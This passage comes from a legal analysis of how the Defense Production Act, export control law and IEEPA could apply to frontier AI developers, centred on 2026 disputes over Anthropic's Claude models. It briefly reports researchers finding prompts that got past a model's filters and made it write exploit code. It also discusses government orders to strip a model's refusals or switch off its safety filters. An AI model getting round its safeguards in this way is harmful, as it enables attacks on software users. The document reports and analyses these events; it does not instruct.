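| How much computing power could it switch to military work within 30 days, and what would prevent it from switching more? | Whether to give the developer's orders for chips or other supplies a priority rating |
| Which defense suppliers depend on its models, and how have the models failed in their work? | Whether to pay for a second source |
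| How does it protect its weights from theft or sabotage? | Whether to fund better security |
| How much of its research do AI agents do, and how quickly can staff stop them? | Whether the military can rely on the developer if those agents malfunction |

The last question would have seemed strange in an older industry survey, but companies already collect this kind of data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

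Commerce would then have to explain why it could not get the information elsewhere. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could argue that a state regulator is an "other responsible agency" with adequate data. The government could reply that state laws have gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to attacks involving OpenAI. The government could add that reports about public safety seldom cover spare capacity for military work. Developers could also point to their voluntary disclosures, but this objection is weaker because the condition refers to data held by agencies and a company can stop volunteering.

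The survey should also have an end date, with a new statement of purpose before any repeat. Commerce planned to collect its 2024 reports under an existing paperwork clearance for ordinary industry surveys, and said the added hours required no change to it. That was risky because federal law protects people from penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks a valid clearance. A company could have argued that quarterly questions about self-replicating software went far beyond the "few non-standard questions" the clearance allowed. A separate clearance would take longer to obtain but would remove that defense.

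## Ordering a developer to serve the government on its terms

Answering a survey under section 705 takes staff time and requires a developer to disclose some confidential information. An order under section 101, the core of Title I, can divert computing power from the developer's other customers. On the broadest reading, such an order could also change which requests the developer's model refuses.

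### The wording of section 101

Section 101, codified in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, begins with the priorities power, the government's right to be served first. To ensure this priority, the president may also require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept the contract and perform it.

The power to compel acceptance stops a company from escaping the priority by turning the contract down. How far that power goes depends on which words a judge stresses. A developer would point to the stated purpose and argue that if compulsion exists only to secure a place in the queue, it covers only products that already have a queue. The government would stress "capable" and argue that the power covers any company that could do the work, whether or not it normally does. No court has chosen between these readings.

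The priorities power excludes contracts of employment, so an order that binds a company cannot make a particular engineer work on the project. This exception probably matters more for AI than it did for steel, since only a small group of people know how to train a given frontier model and any of them could resign.

The allocation power has fewer limits in its text. Congress added "services" to that clause only in 1991, which matters because remote access to a model looks more like a service than a material. Remote access could arguably still count as a material, though, because the Act defines "materials" to include services "ancillary to the use" of a product.

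The label "material" or "service" could decide whether section 101(b) protects civilian customers, because the president must make its findings of scarcity and hardship only to control the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market. Reserving part of a developer's capacity for the military would not control that market, but dividing the rest among hospitals, banks and software companies would. Trump made the required findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020, when he authorized health officials to control their distribution. For remote access, the government could argue that it needs no findings, because Congress never added "services" to section 101(b).

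### How a company answers a rated order

Section 101 also requires agencies to issue rules on how they use these powers. In 2012, President Obama delegated the powers over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department. Its procedure for rated orders is in 15 C.F.R. part 700. Commerce lets other agencies, including the Defense Department, rate orders for approved programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) extended rated orders to homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. An agency could therefore rate an order for a model that helps defend the power grid against hackers.

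Commerce delegates only the power to assign ratings, so Hegseth's officials could rate an order. Under the current delegations, an allocation order covering an AI developer would have to come from Commerce or the president.

Every rated order needs a rating with a program symbol, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. The company must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10. For emergency preparedness orders, the government can shorten the deadline to 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and to six if it has already struck.

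The company normally has to accept. It cannot refuse because it has promised its capacity to ordinary customers, and it cannot charge more or impose different terms than it does for comparable orders. If it cannot deliver on the stated date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may refuse outright on five grounds:

| Ground for refusal | How it might apply to an AI developer |
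|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment | The buyer rejects a usage policy that binds every customer |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | The buyer wants a retrained model, or a copy of weights that the developer never sells |
| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The buyer wants an unreleased model that the developer uses for its own research |
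| The buyer, if it is not the U.S. government, makes the item itself | A defense contractor orders a service that it also provides |
| Accepting would violate another Commerce order under the Act or a related law | Commerce has already committed the same capacity elsewhere |

A company can use these grounds only if it treats its customers alike, and Commerce can still direct it to accept the order. If a company has sold some of an item it makes for its own use, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of production it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. A developer that had sold a few partners access to an unreleased model could not refuse the Pentagon entirely.

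### A rated order for computing capacity

A hypothetical developer runs its model on 50,000 chips. Commercial customers use 40,000 of them, a DO order accepted in January uses 4,000 until April 30, and 6,000 are spare. On Monday, March 2, 2026, the developer receives a Pentagon order rated DO-A7, where A7 stands for defense electronic and communications equipment. The Pentagon wants access to the existing model from April 6, on dedicated machines with the capacity of 12,000 chips.

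The developer has until Monday, March 23, to reply. With a DX rating, the deadline would be March 16. The developer's engineers find that they cannot separate the machines from the public service before April 20, so the rules forbid it to accept the April 6 date. On March 20 it explains the delay in writing and offers to accept the order for April 20. The Pentagon agrees.

The rules allow the developer to disrupt other customers only as much as it must to meet the delivery date, so it uses its spare chips first. It rents another 2,000 from a cloud company, which has no other suitable machines. The developer must put the same DO-A7 rating on the rental order, and the cloud company must then fill that order ahead of unrated ones. Commercial customers give up the remaining 4,000 chips.

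| Capacity on April 20 | Total chips | Used for the new order | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | 40,000 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Earlier DO order | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Spare | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Rented | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52,000** | **12,000** | **40,000** |

The commercial customers lose a tenth of their capacity. If they sue over the interruption, the developer can rely on the immunity in section 707.

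The rating would matter more if the Pentagon asked for 50,000 chips. With a DO rating, the developer could not take chips from the earlier DO order, so it could supply only 48,000 on April 20 and would have to offer to deliver the full amount on May 1. With a DX rating, it would take 2,000 chips from the earlier order and deliver all 50,000 on April 20. Commercial customers would keep 2,000 chips under the DO rating and none under the DX rating. The developer could then object that the Pentagon was ordering more than it needed, which the rules forbid, or was controlling the civilian market without the findings that section 101(b) requires.

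### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the terms of use, not priority access. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the Act is ordinarily used to get priority access to products that other customers already buy, and this extends to software. The Pentagon had agreed in its contract with Anthropic not to use the company's model, Claude, for purposes such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

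On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. If he had given Anthropic a DX order at that meeting, the rules would have allowed the company until March 10 to answer. That Friday, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was ready to take unprecedented steps against a company worth $380 billion.

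Hegseth also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein finds this hard to reconcile with a DPA order, which assumes that the military badly needs the company's technology. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, because a military that depends on a model has good reason to worry about a supplier that can restrict its use. The Pentagon then pursued the supply-chain designation, and the courts never had to rule on the DPA threat.

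The threat could have worked without a court ruling. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written that having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation, without using it. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, xAI for classified work and the others for unclassified work.

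### The same model without the contract limits

Hegseth most likely wanted Claude as it was, without the restrictions in the contract. The government could describe this as an order for an existing product, because the weights and abilities would stay the same and Anthropic would have no engineering to do. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone.

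Under the priorities power, the dispute would probably be about the company's right to refuse a buyer who rejects its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A ban on certain uses is a term of sale in the ordinary sense. The government could reply that the phrase concerns price, credit and delivery, and that a seller should not decide what an army does with its purchases.

Section 707 gives the developer some help because it forbids companies to impose "different terms and conditions" on rated orders than on comparable ones, which suggests that Congress expected the government to buy on the seller's normal terms. A developer that applies the same policy to everyone complies, but it would lose this argument if it had quietly waived its limits for a favored customer.

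Commerce could also order the company to accept the government's terms. The developer would then have to show that the order exceeded the statute, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide that question without deferring to Commerce's reading of the statute.

The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. A developer could answer that allocating means dividing a supply among users, so the conditions naturally apply to the users, as when the Truman administration decided what factories could make with rationed steel. On that reading, the clause would more readily let a president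 limit what the Pentagon does with Claude than remove limits from Anthropic's contract.

This is a close question, but the government has a stronger case here than it would for any demand to alter the model. The answer might also depend on the filters that developers commonly run around the model to block some requests before an answer reaches the customer. Under the rules, a buyer can ask for "a minor variation in size or design" in a rated order before production starts without it counting as a new order. Government lawyers could call switching off a filter such a variation, although the phrase was plainly written for manufactured goods.

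Even if the Pentagon wins on the contract terms, the model might still refuse some of its requests. Developers build many refusals into the weights during training, and these are harder to remove than a contract clause.

### Making the developer retrain its model

To remove such refusals, the developer's staff would have to assemble new training examples, train the model further on many chips, and test whether it still worked properly. Because this would produce a different set of weights, it is much harder to describe the order as a purchase of an existing product.

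The government has a textual argument, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Anthropic trained Claude, so it is "capable" of training the model further. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act to allow compulsory contracts for products that a company does not ordinarily make.

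Baker himself disagrees. In his view, Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant it, and it did not. The agencies' documents are also inconsistent. In its guide for contractors, FEMA tells a business to accept a rated order if it normally sells the material or service and can meet the delivery terms. The Transportation Department's rule lets a company refuse a service "not capable of being performed". Commerce's rule, which would govern an AI order, lets a company refuse a service "not performed". A developer that could retrain its model but never does so for customers could refuse under Commerce's wording, unless Commerce directed otherwise. A developer that already adapts models for individual buyers would have a weaker objection, because retraining would be a service it performs.

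The major questions doctrine may support the narrower reading less than Rozenshtein suggests, because an order to equip the armed forces is close to the center of national security, where several justices would apply the doctrine weakly or not at all. The ordinary meaning of the statute's words gives a developer a safer argument. Giving priority to a contract means moving it ahead of others, and allocating a service means deciding who gets it. Neither term naturally describes an instruction to redesign a product.

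If the safeguards concerned biological weapons, the developer would have another defense. Section 104 of the Act bars the government from using Title I to make a private company assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities, unless the president or a cabinet-level designee personally authorizes it.

### Apple and the locked phones

The nearest precedent for compelled redesign comes from criminal investigations. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI asked courts to make Apple help unlock suspects' iPhones, in one case by writing special software. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to exercise their jurisdiction. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused because he concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". A magistrate judge in California did order Apple to write the software, but the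 FBI got into that phone another way and dropped the case before any appeal.

The comparison with the All Writs Act helps the developer less than it first appears. Rozenshtein notes that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to perform contracts. Courts applying the All Writs Act also ask whether assisting the government would unreasonably burden the company, but section 101 of the DPA contains no such test.

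The Brooklyn judge's attention to the powers Congress had withheld is more useful to a developer. Congress let the DPA's requisition powers expire in 1953, so a developer could argue that a president should not regain part of that control over private property by calling it allocation. The government would reply that requisitioning means taking property, while a developer under a rated order keeps its model and gets paid for the work.

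### Whether training choices are speech

Compelled retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If a developer expresses its values when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, an order to remove the refusals makes it express values it rejects. The closest ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Several justices questioned how far this reasoning extends, and Justice Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the judgments to an AI tool.

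Safeguards differ from that example in a way that helps the developer, because people at the company decide in advance what the model should refuse and train it accordingly. But a social media feed presents content to the public, whereas a model that sorts intercepted messages for the Pentagon or steers a drone may not communicate anything people would see as the developer's opinion.

The government would probably cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools kept out military recruiters. The Court held that hosting recruiters did not make a school endorse the military's policies. A developer would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not compel a designer to create wedding websites whose message she rejected.

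An order for priority access resembles the recruiters' case, because the developer gives the military the same service as everyone else. Retraining looks more like the website case, because staff would have to create something to order. The comparison with the website case is strongest when the Pentagon wants a model to write things the developer finds objectionable, and weakest when it wants a model to control a machine. It does little to help a developer keep its contract limits, since those govern the customer's conduct rather than the model's answers.

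A judge who decided that section 101 does not authorize compelled retraining would have no need to rule on any of this.

### The bill to confine Title I to emergencies

Congress may soon change the statute. The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but lawmakers extended it to December 11 through the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) covers that law, which Trump signed on September 2.

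The main proposal for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let a president use the priorities and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

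Under that bill, Hegseth could not have relied on the needs of national defense alone. The president would first have had to connect the dispute over Claude to an emergency, which is a modest obstacle for an administration willing to declare one. The changes the research service describes would limit when a president may use Title I, but they would not settle whether the president can use it to demand a new product.

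The threat to Anthropic has also made the Act's renewal more contentious. Two senior Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the Act, warned in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that using it against American companies in this way would destroy its bipartisan support.

Even if the Act lapses, agencies could arguably place new rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A developer that signed such a contract before the lapse might therefore keep receiving orders it must fill first.

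## Restricting who may use a model through export controls

Hegseth never issued the DPA order he threatened in February 2026. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to bar foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order after eighteen days. No judge ruled on it, so the best guide to its legality is the text of the statute and the regulations.

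### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was released to the public with filters that block many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters. The model pointed out several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts of the government's role differ. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had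 tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has regularly sent them to semiconductor companies about particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered exports of both models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but he gave no evidence. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties.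 Under ECRA, the 2018 export control statute, a willful violation can bring twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the DPA's maximum.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to both while evaluating them.

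Anthropic called the bypass minor. When it tested other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

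On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

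Lutnick made the withdrawal conditional on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane, a law firm that sued over the order, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating the requirement and promised no hearing or appeal.

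The June 12 order covered two models, but the commitments also cover models Anthropic has not yet built. In an August letter, five senators asked what legal authority the government relies on when it uses the threat of export controls to seek changes to a model (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick cited section 4817 of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security issues under it.

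Section 4817 deals with emerging and foundational technologies that existing controls do not cover. The president must run a regular process, involving the Defense, State and Energy departments and a period for public comment, to identify those that are essential to national security. Commerce then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to" that process. The department can publish rules or impose interim controls. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control.

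Section 744.22 grew out of a January 2021 rule on foreign military intelligence. It lets the bureau tell a company that "specific exports" need a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews license applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

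| | Section 4817 | Section 744.22(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce may control | Technology identified through the interagency process | Any item subject to the export regulations |
| Geographic reach | Any country | Named countries, and their military intelligence services anywhere |
| What must happen first | Identification, in a process that includes public comment | A finding of unacceptable risk |

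Lutnick's order applied worldwide and came without public comment. Section 4817 can support a worldwide control and section 744.22(b) a quick letter, but neither clearly supports an order that was both worldwide and immediate.

### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A person with a model's weights has the information needed to run it, so weights fit this definition fairly well. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes weights as the cleanest fit for export controls. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not identify which controlled items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are necessary to develop, produce or use.

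The Biden administration had tried to settle the status of model weights by rule. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was mainly about chips, but it also added an entry to the technology category of the control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The rule did not control published weights, or the weights of unpublished models weaker than the best published ones.

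In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". As a result, the control list had no entry for model weights when Commerce wanted to restrict Fable 5 a year later. The rule might not have covered Fable 5 anyway, because it used the same threshold as Biden's reporting order, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach that threshold.

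The missing entry matters less under section 744.22(b), which covers unlisted items and software as well as technology. But the government runs into another problem if it calls the weights software. The rule on "deemed exports" treats a release to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but it applies only to technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write. It excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A developer could argue that weights are more like object code, because nobody writes them by hand and people use them only by running them. To keep the weights from a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the government therefore needs them to count as technology.

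### Is remote access an export?

Fable 5's customers never receive the weights, so the order could lawfully stop them only if remote access is an export of the model.

Commerce's earlier opinions suggest that it is not. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet provides a service and does not export the machines or software involved. It applied similar reasoning in 2011 to foreign staff who maintain cloud systems, and in 2014 to software that customers run on a provider's servers without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone.

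When Congress defined "export" in ECRA in 2018, after all of these statements, it did not mention remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. A developer could cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked power over remote access, although lawmakers sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

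The government could argue that selling access to a frontier model gives away much more than renting out a computer does. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. If enough answers let a competitor copy the model's abilities, access might amount to a gradual transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts this, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. The distillation argument also supports limiting suspiciously heavy use better than it supports barring a student from asking for help with an essay.

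Individual answers are a more promising basis for control than access to the model. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's outputs could count as technology. Export rules already cover technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defenses, although they exempt ordinary work on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If Fable 5 gave a customer in Russia instructions for developing such software, those instructions could be an export even if access to the model was not. But Lutnick's license requirement covered the models as a whole, and almost all of their answers contain no controlled technology.

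| Transaction | Is it an export under the existing rules? |
|---|---|
| A developer copies a model's weights to a data center in Frankfurt | Yes, if the weights are an item subject to the regulations |
| A Canadian engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Yes, if they count as technology |
| A customer in Paris sends a question to a server in Virginia | Probably not, under Commerce's own opinions |
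| A Canadian visiting Texas sends the same question | Even less likely, since the answer does not leave the country |
| The model explains to a foreign customer how to develop intrusion software | Probably, but only for that answer |

Commerce might have avoided the question of whether access is an export by using section 744.6 of the regulations, which restricts certain "support" by Americans for foreign military intelligence. Support can include performing a service, and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, the 2021 rule that introduced these limits, made clear that they apply even when the items involved are not subject to the export regulations. The government could therefore have forbidden Anthropic to serve Chinese or Russian military intelligence. But according to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not rely on this section, and courts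 normally judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave for it. The section also would not justify cutting off a Canadian programmer with no link to any intelligence service.

### A worldwide ban under a rule about named countries

A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for an order covering every foreigner. The words "specific exports" suggest that the bureau should identify particular transactions. The regulation also defines a "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as work on certain weapons and military equipment that supports an intelligence service of the armed forces. Finding a bug in a bank's website would not qualify by itself.

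The government can reasonably reply that the section depends on where an item might end up, which the first customer's address may do little to show. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account under a false name, pay through a company in Paris and hide the computer's location. Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably check its users' nationality. If neither the company nor the government could tell which accounts were dangerous, officials could argue that each foreign account carried some risk of diversion. The section also covers items going to a military-intelligence user for any purpose, so the government could avoid the narrow definition of "use" in those cases. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement unprecedented.

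But under such a wide reading, almost any online service that could help a spy would need a license for all its foreign customers. That reading also poorly explains the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, since the company knows who they are and can check them individually. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, which suggests a narrower order was possible from the start. A court might accept a broad ban for a few days while a company builds better checks, but should be harder to persuade as the weeks pass.

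Section 4817 avoids the geographic problem. Commerce must consider the countries and users involved when it sets the level of control, but it may require licenses for every destination. It did so in 2024 for quantum computing items and some advanced chip-making equipment, as ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* reports. Commerce imposed those controls through a published rule that applied to all exporters. For Fable 5, the government would also have to explain how it complied with section 4817's process for identifying technology.

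### The missing interagency review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Asked by a member about the evidence, he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, does such assessments.

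Kessler's answer works for section 744.22(b), which mentions no interagency process. It leaves the question open for section 4817, because interim controls under that section apply to technology "identified pursuant to" the process. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, how Commerce could bypass it. They also asked whether he relied on another part of ECRA, which lets Commerce notify individual companies that they need a license. That general power would help the government explain the form of the order, but it would not remove the conditions in section 4817.

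The government could make two arguments here, but neither fits the text very well. It could argue that an interim control exists for emergencies and would be pointless if Commerce first had to wait for public comments. But "interim" could mean the time between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule for it. The government could also argue that the process has already considered AI, since Commerce asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included machine learning. But asking whether to control machine learning in 2018 did not identify a model that Anthropic would release eight years later.

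Commerce had used section 4817 before, but through published rules. Lutnick's letter seems to have been the first interim control it imposed under the section by writing to a single company, so the government had no earlier practice of that kind to cite. Its safest course in court would have been to cite section 744.22(b) to justify the lack of process and to defend the worldwide ban as a short emergency measure.

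### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued.

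Legion claimed that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced a serious obstacle because ECRA bars most lawsuits under that Act.

Legion brought a claim under IEEPA, although Lutnick had not cited that law. It argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from certain controls. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But Commerce may not use section 4817 to control any technology described in IEEPA's list of exceptions, so Legion had a stronger argument against the half of the order based on that section than the essay suggests. The protection has exceptions for some information already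 under export control, and section 744.22(b) contains no limit like the one in section 4817.

No court considered any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Published weights and the encryption cases

An export order would have faced additional objections if Anthropic had put Fable 5's weights on the internet. The regulations exempt most technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, this exemption gave Anthropic a plausible defense in June. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic sold access to the model and kept the weights, so customers had nothing to pass on. The exemption fits published weights much better.

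The First Amendment questions date from the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it, but officials told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel therefore treated the license requirement as a prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before speaking. It found that the rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate deadlines and judicial review. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first, so the panel's reasoning is influential but not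 binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code without a license, but needed one to export the same code electronically. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. The court also recognized that code performs functions, and that national security might justify regulating them. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new, looser export rules.

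Neither court considered anything like model weights. People write source code for computers and other programmers to read, while weights come out of a training run, and even their developer cannot read most of them as statements. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly said it was not treating all software as expressive. The government could also argue that the danger of weights lies in what they do when someone runs them. The musical score comparison helps the developer somewhat, because researchers study published weights to learn how models work and share the results. A developer's decision to publish may also be expressive, whether or not the weights themselves are.

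A court that applied *Junger* to model weights would probably ask whether a license requirement served an important security interest without restricting more expression than necessary. The government would have a strong interest in acting before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterward. But it would have trouble justifying an order with no stated criteria, such as the June letter, especially if other published models could do the same things.

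Commerce could also rewrite the exemption, as it did in 2020 to keep control over certain files for 3D-printing guns even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for model weights would remove the developer's easiest defense under the regulations, and the case would then depend largely on the *Bernstein* and *Junger* arguments.

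## Blocking foreign dealings under emergency economic powers

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic dealt with American models going to foreigners. IEEPA also covers imports, payments, services and investments, so a president could use it to keep a Chinese model out of the United States or to stop Americans from funding the company that built it. The law is at the center of the modern American sanctions system (Casey and Rennack 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by the legal research group LawAI, presidents relied solely or mainly on IEEPA in 65 of the 71 emergencies they had declared under the 1976 procedure.

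### What a president may do with foreign property

The declared threat must come at least substantially from abroad. Brookings' *IEEPA and its limits*, a summary of a panel discussion, notes that Congress did not define "unusual and extraordinary threat." A challenger has a stronger argument under the next subsection of the statute, which forbids the president to use the powers "for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat. A court that accepts the emergency can still ask whether the order has anything to do with it. For example, an emergency over foreign hackers would not support a ban on a chatbot for spreading Chinese propaganda.

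Most sanctions work by blocking property. The foreign owner keeps title, but nobody may sell, move or use the property without a license from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The president may take ownership only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack or helped with them. George W. Bush used this power to confiscate Iraqi government funds in 2003.

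Anyone who breaks an order risks a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. As under section 707 of the DPA, nobody can sue a company for complying with an order in good faith.

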